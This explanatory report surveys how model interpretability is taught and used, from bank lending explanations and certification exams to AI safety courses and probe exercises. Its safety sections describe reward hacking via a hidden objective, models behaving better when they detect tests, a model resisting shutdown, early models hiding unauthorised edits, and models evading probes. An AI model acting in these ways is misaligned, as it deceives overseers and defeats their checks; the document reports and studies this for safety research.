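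The rest of the guidance is optional too. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the national bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC also cancelled its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

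The OCC has since written a separate framework for examiners, mostly about generative AI and agents. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order of October 2026. OCC (2026) includes credit decisions among the uses examiners may look at, but NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports criticism from the campaign group Better Markets that the framework doesn't address what happens when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons. The duty to give reasons doesn't depend on this framework. The April guidance wouldn't cover a language model that decided on loans, but the bank using it would still owe every refused applicant specific and accurate reasons.

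### Paperwork, or a reason to look

A common and partly justified worry about compliance teaching is that engineers learn to produce documents instead of understanding their models. A bank can keep thorough records on a model that has a serious flaw. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says that SR 11-7 led banks to spend heavily on documentation and regular validation, and that both the industry and the OCC thought people were applying it more rigidly than intended.

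Explanations can also become a formality. SmarterArticles reports that researchers in Germany have shown that, for mathematical reasons, people can't use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether a decision about them was wrong. The loan example shows why this is plausible. If the lender's records wrongly show that the applicant has been in a job for one year instead of ten, SHAP will correctly report that time in the job lowered the score, but its calculation can't reveal that the record is false.

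But the applicant knows. Someone with ten years in the same job who gets a letter citing "length of employment" has good reason to complain, and without the letter might have applied elsewhere. Probably the best argument for compliance teaching is that a legal duty to give reasons brings in someone who has information the engineer lacks and a strong motive to use it. Colorado's requirement to show people the data should make this more effective, because the applicant will be able to find the wrong number directly.

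The law also leads people inside a firm to examine its models. A lender that must give reasons for thousands of refusals has to work out what those reasons are, and an engineer who repeatedly sees the same strange one may investigate. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that US examiners have begun asking about AI in routine examinations, so each bank needs someone who can answer. Banks' internal auditors ask similar questions. In November the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). That warning gives lenders a specific reason to check time in the current job, the input that counted most against the application in the worked example.

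The evidence here covers what the law requires and how firms and supervisors respond to it. It doesn't cover what people learned from Hall and colleagues' book, so it doesn't prove that teaching compliance makes engineers more careful. Only a later classroom experiment directly tests whether a written policy improves explanations.

Refusal notices also leave out every approval, because lenders send them only to people they turn down. Suppose a coding error treats every missing payment record as a perfect one. The lender will approve some people it should have refused, and they will get no notice and have no reason to complain. An engineer who checks explanations only for refused applicants would miss the error until the loans went bad. An engineer who had learned to use the same SHAP values for debugging would check the approvals too.

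## AI safety courses

AI safety courses teach interpretability because a capable model might behave well whenever somebody tests it and badly later. This problem differs from that of a lender, which has to explain a single credit refusal to the applicant. Students mostly work on language models, and they learn to read and change the numbers inside a network more than to draw SHAP plots.

### Five courses and their reasons

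ARENA is a five-week programme in London that trains people for technical work on AI safety and publishes its exercises free online. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour online course with small-group discussions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). Northeastern University (2026) and Stanford (2026) ran courses on mechanistic interpretability in spring 2026.

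| Course | Reason for studying interpretability | Entry requirements | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | To contribute to AI safety research | Good Python, a coding test, an interview | Programming exercises and a project |
| BlueDot Impact | To find bugs and bias, and detect deception | Basic knowledge of how language models learn | Reading, writing, discussion and a debate |
| AI Safety Book | To explain decisions, hold developers accountable and detect deception | Little, since one chapter covers the basics of AI | Review questions |
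| Northeastern University | To detect lies, learn from AI and understand intelligence | Linear algebra, probability, deep learning, Python, PyTorch | A research paper |
| Stanford | To understand how models process information | An application | Notebooks, and a figure reproduced from a published paper |

Few of these courses give safety as the only reason to study interpretability. BlueDot Impact's *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability* starts with bugs and biases, such as a hiring model that uses race, and then covers models that deceive people, flatter them or cheat to get a better score. The chapter *Single Agent Safety* in Hendrycks's book lists a lack of transparency among the causes of dangerous behaviour, but two of the reasons for transparency in the book's review questions, a possible right to an explanation and developers' liability, are closer to compliance than to safety.

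David Bau, who teaches the Northeastern course, begins Bau Lab's *Prologue* with a more everyday worry. Bau asked an AI agent to improve a program that draws fractals, and the program grew from 780 lines to more than 18,500. It works very well, but Bau understands perhaps a tenth of it. Bau then argues that people may need an "AI lie detector".

Stanford's course description doesn't mention safety, although its students learn several of the same techniques as ARENA's. A reader therefore can't tell how a course is framed from the techniques it teaches or the way it is marked. Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* allots 75% of the mark to reproducing a key figure from a paper and explaining it well enough for a classmate to follow. Northeastern's teams, each with a PhD student from another field, try to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Both courses train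 researchers, as Cambridge's does, and neither has students decide whether a system is safe to release.

### Who takes them, and where they go

ARENA had 571 applications for the round that ended in June 2026, and 26 people finished. The organisers select first for how likely applicants are to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general. Only four of the 26 had more than a year's experience as professional software engineers, while twelve had a doctorate or were studying for one. ARENA reports that the previous round had 29 participants. It taught another 27 in autumn 2025, bringing the total for the three rounds to 82 people in about ten months.

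Six participants in ARENA's latest group had full-time safety jobs lined up when the course ended, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of attending. These numbers can't measure how much ARENA changes careers, especially because ARENA collected them on the last day.

Participants also rated their own skills out of 10, and their average rose from 3.7 to 6.4 for mechanistic interpretability and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evals. Nine people named interpretability as their favourite part and one named evals. Some reported getting through only about half of the interpretability material, so the lower final rating may be accurate.

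BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and says "100s" of them now work on making AI go well. Alumni work at organizations including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, but BlueDot doesn't give a number for each employer, and its totals cover all its courses. One software engineer writes in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the interpretability unit changed what they were working on. This is direct evidence that teaching affected practice, but it comes from a single enthusiast.

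AI safety courses prepare people for a small field. In an October 2026 interview, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. Most machine learning engineers are not in that group.

### Training a probe

Interpretability is the largest chapter of ARENA's curriculum, with 12 sets of exercises, as Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* explains. In one set, students build linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads one piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. *New ARENA material* describes the exercise as a replication of *The Geometry of Truth*, a paper by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. The simplest version goes like this:

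1. Collect statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Amman is in Jordan." *Tutorial*, a separate guide to the same experiment, uses 1,486 statements about cities.
2. Run each statement through a language model and save the activations at its last word in one layer. The small model in the guide has 24 layers, with 896 numbers in each.
3. Average the activations for the true statements, do the same for the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The resulting list of 896 numbers is the "truth direction".
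4. To score a new statement, multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. A high score means "true".
5. Test the probe on statements it has not seen, preferably about other subjects.
6. Add the direction to the activations of a false statement, let the model finish its calculation, and see whether its answer changes.

Suppose each statement has two activations instead of 896, and the true statements average (4, 2) while the false ones average (2, 3). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (2, −1), so a statement's score is twice its first number minus its second. The true average scores 6 and the false average scores 1, which suggests a cut-off at the midpoint, 3.5. A new statement with activations (3.5, 2) scores 5, so the probe labels it true.

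Even if the probe labels nearly every city statement correctly, it may not be detecting truth. *ARENA chapter 1.3.1 · Linear Probes* explains that a probe can pick up a pattern that merely accompanies truth. In this dataset, a probe could detect that a city and a country belong together. It would then also label "The city of Amman is not in Jordan" as true. Adding negative statements to the test would expose the mistake.

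The last step tests whether the model uses the information. For example, if a false statement has activations (2, 3), adding the direction gives (4, 2), the average for true statements. If the model then calls the statement true, the direction affects its answer. If the answer doesn't change, the model may hold the information at that point without relying on it. Marks and Tegmark made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

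A large enough push in almost any direction can disturb a network, so a careful student repeats the last step with a push of the same size in a random direction. ARENA deliberately teaches students to question their results in this way. In a later exercise, students work out why an attempt to steer a model failed. In another, they study a model that took steps to avoid shutdown before finishing its tasks, and test whether there is a harmless explanation, such as confusion about its instructions.

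Northeastern's students do a related exercise called activation patching. They run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If copying one activation changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that part of the network probably carries information about the city.

### What SHAP can't distinguish

Suppose a model tells a user that Amman is in Syria. SHAP could score how much each word of the question contributed to that answer, compared with a baseline. The error has at least two possible causes. The model may have learned the wrong country, or it may represent the right one internally but still give the wrong one.

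If both kinds of model gave the same answers to every version of the question, their SHAP scores would be identical, because SHAP uses only inputs and outputs. A probe might still distinguish them. If the probe labels "Amman is in Syria" as false while the model gives it as an answer, the mismatch should be investigated. The SHAP plot shows which inputs moved this output, while the probe shows what information the model has and, with the last step of the exercise, whether the model uses it.

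The second half of ARENA's probe exercise comes closer to a lie detector and uses work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo's researchers trained probes on a model they had told to answer honestly or dishonestly, then tested them on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught at least 95% of deceptive replies.

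That result is impressive, but the probe would be hard to use in a product with heavy traffic. If 100 replies in a million are deceptive, the probe catches about 95 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged replies is deceptive. The researchers thought the probes were promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

The test cases are also a weakness. Researchers can label a statement about Amman as true or false with certainty, but nobody has a large set of replies known to come from a model that was deceiving people without being instructed to. A probe that detects instructed lying may miss this uninstructed deception, which worries safety researchers most.

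### Amodei's case for urgency

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known argument that interpretability matters for safety in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argues that a model's behaviour emerges from training rather than being written directly by developers, so they can't rule out that it has learned a tendency to deceive people or seek power, which a deceptive model would try to hide. He also thinks this is why the debate about the danger remains unresolved, with neither side able to produce decisive evidence.

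Interpretability could provide that evidence. Amodei compares the goal to a medical scan that would reveal many kinds of problems, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that attackers could use. Developers would train a model, scan it, and fix the problems they found. Amodei expected such a scan to be five to ten years away, but he thought very powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so he considered the work urgent. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

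The essay also argues that the legal duty to explain lending decisions rules out some opaque models. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) treats this compliance argument as secondary and calls internal transparency a basic requirement for an aligned system, because people should understand what a system is doing before they trust it to act.

A 2025 Anthropic experiment, included as a reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, gives the argument some support. Researchers trained a model to have the hidden objective of exploiting known faults in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to it, failed.

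The experiment is good but small. The successful teams also had the training data, so interpretability alone doesn't explain their success. Every team knew there was something to find, and Adebayo and colleagues' work on hospital tags suggests that this kind of warning makes a big difference.

### Whether safety depends on it

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability work at Google DeepMind, has become one of the field's main doubters. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no way to gain a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking before competition pushes companies to release very powerful ones. He prefers several imperfect safeguards, each of which might catch what the others miss.

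Nanda still expects interpretability to be one of them. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda describes becoming "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works. Results from Nanda's team help explain this. The team had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activations into separate, understandable features. In March 2025 it reported that ordinary linear probes did better at detecting harmful requests, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

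Google DeepMind's wider safety plan gives interpretability a similar role. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on two defences, training models to behave well and building systems that limit the damage if they don't, and uses interpretability to improve both. In Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak lists as an open question whether looking inside a model can achieve anything that studying it from outside can't.

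AI safety courses teach this disagreement. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* assigns *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* alongside an interview with Nanda. In *Week 6* of MAIA's course, which is run by MIT students, participants read Amodei's case and Nanda's reply and are expected to be able to argue both. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group, spends its last two weeks on when interpretability works and what role it should have in reducing risk.

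BlueDot's unit ends with students debating whether mechanistic interpretability will lead to safe AI. In *Necessary, not sufficient*, a member of the team that argued "no" sets out its arguments, which vary in strength:

- Interpretability can't stop somebody from stealing a safe model and misusing it. This is true, but it applies to nearly every method of making models safer.
- The methods don't scale to the largest models. This was a stronger objection a few years ago, since Anthropic now applies some of them to its leading models before release.
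- A capable model could learn to do the same computation in a way that the monitor misses. This seems the most serious. The danger is greatest if developers train a model against a probe, because training then rewards anything that keeps the probe quiet. A probe kept only for testing should stay useful for longer.

The opposing team's best point was that behavioural tests can't distinguish a safe model from one that has not yet had a reason to misbehave. Nanda could accept that and still doubt that interpretability will reliably tell them apart. The two sides disagree about how good the evidence from inside a model can get, and the results so far favour Nanda's view. With 2027 only weeks away, interpretability has produced useful warnings but nothing like Amodei's scan.

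One participant in ARENA's 2026 course asked whether the course should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities. But the alternatives also have problems. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring, and a model's written reasoning may not fully describe its computations.

### Two assessments before release

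Anthropic used interpretability to study this problem before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to the model's system card, the developer's report on its abilities and risks, Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in tests but often remarked that it seemed to be in one. Anthropic wanted to know how much of the good behaviour depended on that suspicion.

Researchers compared the model's activations at earlier and later stages of training and found that some internal features connected with fake or suspicious situations had become more active during the alignment tests. When they suppressed these features and ran tests again, the model misbehaved more in some cases. The last step of ARENA's probe exercise uses the same method on a much smaller scale, changing something inside the model to see whether its behaviour changes.

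The result suggests that the original scores were somewhat too favorable, but it cannot show exactly by how much, because suppressing features can disturb other parts of a model's thinking. Interpretability gave people less reason to trust the tests, but Anthropic still judged Sonnet 4.5 better behaved than its predecessors and released it.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more alarming example. In rare cases, early versions of the model took unauthorised actions and then hid them, for instance by keeping their edits out of a project's change history. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes, even where the model's written output left its intentions unclear. The researchers had already found the bad behaviour, and the features helped them decide whether it was accidental.

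Both cases come from one company's accounts of its own models. But they show interpretability being used in a real assessment before release, which most of the courses do not ask students to practise.

### A firm that uses someone else's model

A lender whose chatbot runs on Claude can't repeat either investigation without access to the model's internals. The lender can read the system card, but the card describes how the model behaved in Anthropic's tests, so the lender can't tell from it whether the chatbot will ignore the lender's price list.

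Firms that download an open model have more options. Training a probe takes little compute, and the small version of the truth exercise doesn't need a graphics processor because it uses activations that somebody has already saved. BlueDot's unit includes a reading on probes that flag made-up facts, an obvious use for a firm. The lender would need a few hundred of its own chatbot's replies, labelled true or false by someone who knows the products, and would have to check that the probe was doing more than recognizing topics that tend to cause errors.

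Since ordinary code can check a fee, a probe makes more sense for claims that no price list covers.

Most practitioners use interpretability on other problems. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 70.6% of respondents had used feature attribution in their recent project. An engineer using SHAP on a credit model usually wants to know why the model refused an applicant, and has no reason to suspect deception. The safety courses offer that engineer little help in choosing a reference group. Their most useful lesson for ordinary work is probably to change whatever an explanation identifies as important and check whether the model's output changes.

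## Certification exams and interview preparation

Many engineers prepare for a new job by studying for a certification exam or practicing interview questions, and neither involves much interpretability. On Amazon's and Google's exams for machine learning engineers, it probably accounts for one or two questions in every 50. The best-known template for system design interviews has no step for it.

### Where the exams put interpretability

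Amazon Web Services (AWS) has two relevant exams. AI Practitioner is for people who use AI but don't necessarily build it, and Machine Learning Engineer is for people with at least a year's experience with AWS's machine learning tools. Google Cloud has a similar exam for engineers. Microsoft certifies data scientists who use its Azure cloud. The IAPP, an association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, certifies AI Governance Professionals.

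| Exam | Part with interpretability | Weight of that part | What candidates should know | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AI Practitioner | Responsible AI | 14% | Why transparent and explainable models are important | SageMaker Model Cards |
| AWS Machine Learning Engineer | Model development | 26% | How to consider interpretability when choosing a model; how to interpret outputs | SageMaker Clarify |
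| Google Cloud Professional Machine Learning Engineer | Model development; monitoring | About 21%; about 13% | Modelling techniques for "interpretability requirements"; explainability; changes in feature attributions | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform |
| Microsoft Azure Data Scientist* | Training and deploying models | 25–30% | How to assess a model by responsible AI principles | Azure Machine Learning |
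| IAPP AI Governance Professional* | Governing AI development | Not checked | Interpretability as one kind of test, alongside bias and security | None |

An asterisk marks entries that rest on general knowledge of the 2025 outlines and not on a check of the current ones.

The weights overstate how much candidates need to know about interpretability, because each part covers many other topics. The bullet points in each exam guide give a better estimate. The table below assumes that a part's questions are divided evenly among its points. If interpretability is one of four examples in a point, the estimate counts a quarter of that point.

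| Exam guide | Points that concern interpretability | Expected questions in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS AI Practitioner, version 1.4 | 5 of 62 | About 3 |
| AWS Machine Learning Engineer, MLA-C01 | 3 of 133 | About 1 |
| Google Cloud, June 2026 | 3 of 52 | About 2 |

The real numbers could easily differ, since neither company promises to spread its questions evenly, but the differences in emphasis are clear enough. In its Machine Learning Engineer guide, AWS (2026) mentions cost in 11 points and interpretability in three. Candidates only need an overall score of 720 on a scale of 100 to 1,000, so someone who gets every interpretability question wrong can still pass.

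### An exam for people who use AI

Of the three exams, AI Practitioner gives interpretability the most prominent place, with a task of its own that AWS words as "Recognize the importance of transparent and explainable models." Version 1.4 is not the newest guide, but CloudCertPrep's *Guidelines for Responsible AI Practice Questions* reports that the April 2026 guide keeps both the task and the 14% weight. The five sample questions on that page cover bias, plagiarism, varied training data, a choice of AWS service and copyright, but not explainability.

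The guide's examples of tools for this task are SageMaker Model Cards, open source models, data and licensing. A model card is a document that records what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it falls short. Cards are useful, but they describe the model as a whole, so a lender could have a complete card for its credit model and still not know why the model rejected a particular applicant.

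Candidates must also identify "tradeoffs between model safety and transparency". The safety courses teach nearly the reverse, that people need to see inside a model to know whether it is safe. AWS's example of the trade-off, measuring interpretability and performance, reflects the familiar claim that readable models are less accurate. In a second interpretation, from one learner's study guide, *Recognize The Importance Of Transparent And Explainable Models*, a company that reveals its chatbot's instructions and safety rules makes them easier for attackers to get around. That conflict is real, but it concerns how much a company should publish. A company could keep its safety rules secret and still study its model as closely as it liked.

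The same study guide lists debugging, fairness checks, compliance audits, user trust and safer deployment as reasons for explainability. Of its five practice questions, one is about why explainability is important "in regulated environments", and none is about how an explanation could expose a bug. The emphasis on compliance and trust suits this exam's candidates better than it would suit engineers, because AWS doesn't expect the candidates to build models or analyse them mathematically.

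### An engineering exam and a discontinued product

The guide to the Machine Learning Engineer exam covers interpretability under model development. Candidates should know how to consider it when they choose an algorithm, and how to use SageMaker Clarify "to interpret model outputs". Clarify is a part of SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building and running models, and it computes SHAP values and measures bias. The guide's next point covers a separate product for debugging models whose training doesn't converge. An engineer who studies from this list could conclude that explaining a model and debugging it are separate tasks.

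Amazon's documentation is broader than the exam guide. AWS's *Model Explainability* lists three groups of uses for explanations: audits and regulation, trust and human decisions, and debugging and improving models. It suggests using Clarify before deployment to understand a model as a whole, and afterwards to debug individual predictions.

It also explains baselines well. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another that they expected, so two people may need different explanations of the same event. The baseline represents what they expected, and engineers typically choose an average or uninformative example. That is why the lender in the earlier example could write two different letters about one refusal. The exam guide doesn't mention choosing a baseline, although Clarify needs one to compute SHAP values.

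Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Clarify in July 2026. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, existing customers can continue to use it, but AWS doesn't plan any new features. AWS tells everyone else to install the free SHAP library, which Clarify itself runs. For language models, AWS recommends evals, but it warns that its product for running them doesn't replace explanations of models trained on tabular data.

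The exam has been slower to change. AWS (2026) offered MLA-C01 in English until 28 September, two months after Clarify closed to new customers, and will offer it in Japanese, Korean and Simplified Chinese until 14 January 2027. According to the exam's main page, the certificate is valid for three years. Some engineers will therefore still hold a valid certificate in 2029 after studying Clarify, which their employers may never have been able to buy.

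An engineer who understands that a SHAP value compares a case with a baseline can switch from AWS's Clarify to the free SHAP library in an afternoon, while one who memorised that "interpret model outputs" goes with "Clarify" has to start again. Critics have long complained that what people learn for vendors' exams doesn't transfer well to other tools. Vendors can fairly reply that employers who run their models on AWS need people who know AWS, and that an exam can test product knowledge cheaply and consistently.

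The next version, MLA-C02, is in a trial period in English. AWS has added generative AI, AI agents and updated guidance on responsible AI, and kept the same main parts. Its announcement doesn't mention interpretability. If the final exam is about as long as the old one, questions on the new topics will have to replace some of the existing questions, of which only about one in 50 covers interpretability.

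### Monitoring a model after release

Google Cloud's *Professional Machine Learning Engineer Certification exam guide* (2026) is more interesting for engineers because it includes interpretability in monitoring as well as development. It lists "feature attribution drift" among the common problems to watch for in a deployed model. Detecting this drift means recording how much each input contributes to predictions when the model is new, repeating the calculation regularly, and alerting an engineer if the pattern changes.

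Suppose a lender's branches start recording time in the current job in months instead of years. Someone with three years in a job now appears to have 36. The model hasn't changed, but this input now contributes far more to the scores, and the monitoring software raises an alert. Without the alert, the lender might not notice the problem until the loans went bad, which could take years.

A simpler check would probably catch this too, since the column's average would have jumped. Attributions help the engineer decide which jumps to investigate first. A small change in a column that drives most decisions may be more urgent than a large change in one the model barely uses.

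This kind of monitoring can't find a fault that was there from the start. If the pneumonia model kept relying on asthma to the same degree every month, the attributions would stay steady and nobody would get an alert. The method therefore helps engineers debug changes in data, but they still have to examine the first set of attributions before release.

The previous edition of Google Cloud's *Professional Machine Learning Engineer Certification exam guide* came closer to requiring that. It included assessing whether an AI system was ready, with fairness and bias as examples. It also included comparing a model's performance with that of simpler models, which is roughly what Rudin wants companies to do before they sell a black box. The June 2026 guide omits both points, which were the most relevant to deciding whether to release a model. Interpretability accounts for about 6% of the points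 in both editions.

The IAPP's exam seems to be the exception, because its 2025 outline includes interpretability among the tests to run on a model during development. But the people who take it mostly oversee AI systems, and the engineers who would have to run the test are more likely to take the AWS or Google exam.

### What a multiple-choice exam could ask

AWS's exams use multiple-choice, matching and ordering questions, and Google doesn't directly assess coding. Candidates can't show on such an exam that they would notice a strange SHAP plot at work.

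But multiple-choice questions could test more judgement than these guides call for. For example, a question could describe a model that predicts which borrowers will default and is 98% accurate on held-out data, but whose most important input by far is the number of reminder letters the lender has sent. It could then ask what the engineer should do first.

- Release the model, because it is accurate on data it has not seen.
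- Collect more training data.
- Find out whether the lender sends these letters only after a missed payment.
- Replace SHAP with LIME and compare the two.

The third answer is right, because the letters probably reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict. A candidate who knows only which product computes attributions would have to guess. The question also doesn't involve any AWS or Google product, so it would stay valid if a company withdrew one.

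Case studies could test more, since each one has several questions about the same scenario. A candidate might have to find the leak, choose a fix and then decide whether the repaired model was ready. Version 1.4 of AWS's AI Practitioner guide listed case studies as a question type, but the current version doesn't.

### Interview books and question lists

Interview preparation leaves more room for judgement, because a candidate has to talk. Chip Huyen's *Introduction to Machine Learning Interviews* (2021), a free online book, has more than 200 questions on technical knowledge and about 30 open-ended ones. Readers have to work out the answers themselves.

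Counting the interpretability questions in a book like this can be hard, because a question can test interpretability without mentioning it. One of Huyen's questions asks what might be wrong with a model that does well on test data but badly in use, and how the candidate would check. A candidate could answer entirely in terms of changed data and coding errors, or could suggest looking at feature importance for a column that leaks the answer, such as the hospital's name in Google's old cancer exercise. A count of questions containing the word "interpretability" would miss this one, although it tests the debugging framing about as well as an interview question could.

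Alexey Grigorev's public list of data science interview questions includes a more direct question: if one input to a linear model has a larger weight than another, is it more important? The answer is no, unless the inputs are on comparable scales. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to a score for every £1,000 of income. If an engineer records income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the weight becomes 0.00001 and every prediction stays the same. The question is elementary, but to answer it correctly candidates must doubt an obvious reading of a model, which nothing in the AWS or Google guides requires.

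In a system design interview, the candidate gets about 45 minutes to plan something like a video recommendation system. Ali Aminian and Alex Xu's *Machine Learning System Design Interview* (2023) teaches a seven-step template: clarify the requirements, frame the problem as a machine learning task, prepare data, develop a model, evaluate it, deploy it and monitor it. The book mentions interpretability as one of several things to weigh when choosing a model. The evaluation step is about metrics, and no step has the candidate examine what the model has learned before deploying it.

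Interpretability does affect the design in one of the book's worked cases. The task is to detect harmful posts on a social network, and the interviewer wants users to know why the company removed a post. Labeling posts only as harmful or harmless wouldn't provide the reason, so the solution predicts each kind of harm separately. The company can then tell a user whether it removed a post for violence or for hate speech.

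This solution is neat and needs no SHAP values, but the explanation it gives is limited. The user learns which rule the model predicts the post broke, but not which words or pictures led to that prediction. An engineer investigating a wrongly removed post would have much the same information.

Aminian's later book with Hao Sheng, *Generative AI System Design Interview* (2024), uses nearly the same template for chatbots and image generators. It again includes a step for evaluation but none for interpretability. The omission is easier to defend here because post-hoc methods suit these systems poorly.

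All of this is advice to candidates. Interview records, scoring sheets or a survey of people who hire engineers would be better evidence of what interviewers ask. Popular books may influence interviews, since interviewers read them too, but they can also include questions that firms no longer ask. A seven-step template is not evidence that interviewers mark candidates down for adding an eighth step.

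### Explaining a refusal to a manager

A typical practice question asks how to explain a prediction to a manager with no technical background. The principles in *Recognize The Importance Of Transparent And Explainable Models* would make a good answer. Executives need the general reasoning and the risks, while practitioners may need details of individual features. Explanations should help people decide what to do next, admit uncertainty, allow for human review, and be consistent across similar situations.

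The earlier scorecard example is a good test of this advice. An applicant got 54 points and needed 60. Suppose a manager asks why the applicant fell short, and a candidate replies, "The score was six points short, mainly because of debt and several recent credit applications. It was fairly close, so a loan officer could take another look."

That answer would probably do well because it is short, avoids jargon, and offers the manager a next step. But the candidate has taken the two lowest SHAP values from the comparison with all applicants, and the manager could easily think that either problem alone was enough to cause the refusal. The model just adds up points, so anyone can check whether that is true.

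| Change to the application | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debt points rise to the average for all applicants | 58 | Refused |
| Points for recent applications rise to the average | 57 | Refused |
| Both changes together | 61 | Approved |
| Points for time in current job rise to the average for people just approved | 60 | Approved |

Neither problem alone explains the refusal, and the answer leaves out time in the current job, the one input that could have changed the result by itself. A stronger candidate would use the comparison with people who were only just approved and name that input, and the manager would understand the answer just as easily.

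Readers can't use the study guide's principles to tell the two answers apart, because the principles all concern how an explanation comes across to its audience, not whether it is faithful to the model. The advice on consistency could conflict with faithfulness. If a model treats two similar applicants differently for a bad reason, accurate explanations of the two decisions will look inconsistent, and a manager ought to see that inconsistency.

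Both answers also assume the model is good enough to keep using, but a manager who asks about one refusal may want to know whether it is. To answer that, the candidate would have to say whether time in the current job is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, and whether the lender has checked that its records of job tenure are accurate.

An interviewer could find out whether a candidate has thought about interpretability by asking "How do you know?" after the first answer. A candidate who has only read a SHAP plot will describe the plot again, but one who has changed the inputs and rerun the model can report what happened to the score.

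## A graduate engineering course and a classroom experiment

Carnegie Mellon University teaches interpretability as part of a course on turning models into products. Students have to deploy and monitor a model as well as train it, so the course is closer to an engineer's job than most of the teaching described so far. Researchers from the university also helped run two classroom experiments in which 194 graduate students had to explain a medical model to nurses and patients. Nearly all the students could run the explanation software, but very few wrote anything a patient could follow.

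### Six reasons in one lecture

Carnegie Mellon University teaches a course called Machine Learning in Production. The slides for its spring 2025 lecture, *Explainability and Interpretability*, list six reasons for explaining a model.

| Reason | What an explanation is for |
|---|---|
| Debugging | Finding out why a prediction was wrong and what the model has actually learned |
| Auditing | Checking that the model uses reasonable rules and treats people fairly |
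| Trust | Letting people see that the model's reasoning matches their own |
| Advice to users | Answering questions such as "What can I do to get the loan?" |
| Law | Meeting the US duty to give refused borrowers specific reasons, and a disputed European right to an explanation |
| Curiosity | Learning about the world from the model |

The lecturers put debugging first and describe it as "the most common use in practice", citing Umang Bhatt and colleagues' interviews with firms. The class exercises are also about debugging. Groups get three minutes to decide how to investigate a system that fails to recognise some signs in some conditions, and another that seems to give low rankings to graduate applicants from historically Black colleges. At the end of the lecture they return to both cases and discuss which methods might help.

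Some of those methods explain the training data instead of the model. For example, engineers can look for influential instances, which are training examples that change the model a lot if it is retrained without them. In the course textbook, *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), Christian Kästner imagines a model that predicts rearrest, whose training data includes one 85-year-old whom the police arrest regularly. That single record could strongly affect how the model treats age, but feature importance would show only that age matters, so an engineer might never find the cause.

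The lecture covers the law in one slide of quotations, and no exercise has students write to a refused borrower. But the lecture does include a useful warning about surrogates, which are readable models trained to imitate an opaque one so that engineers can study it. The lecturers consider surrogates useful for debugging but "likely not sufficient for compliance scenario", because a surrogate may rely on different features from the original. A borrower who is given a false reason usually can't check it against the original model the way an engineer can.

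LIME also fits a surrogate, but only near one prediction. The slide on LIME's weaknesses lists unstable and potentially confusing results but doesn't repeat the warning about compliance, so students could easily miss that the warning applies to LIME too.

In the speaker notes, the lecturers suggest three situations where interpretability may not matter: a model with no significant impact, such as a hobby project; a well-studied problem, such as reading printed text; and, with a question mark, a system that people could game if they understood it. They more or less withdraw the third on a later slide, where they write that secrecy is no defence against gaming. The second is also doubtful, since researchers have studied image recognition for decades, yet the lecture's own debugging exercise is about a system that misreads signs.

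### The textbook chapter and the 2026 course

Kästner's chapter *Explainability* also calls debugging by far the most common use, but pays more attention to the people a model affects. It includes dignity as a purpose, because people are treated as data points when nobody can explain the decisions made about them. Another purpose is to help people appeal decisions based on wrong data.

In a section on the "dark side" of explanations, Kästner adds to the familiar warnings about faithfulness and overconfidence by warning that a dishonest company can choose which details to omit, since any explanation of a complex model has to omit some.

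Kästner observes that developers often want technical explanations that would not suit the product's users. The chapter leaves explanations for users to a later chapter on transparency. This order is sensible for a textbook, but students may learn the tools before they think about who will read the results.

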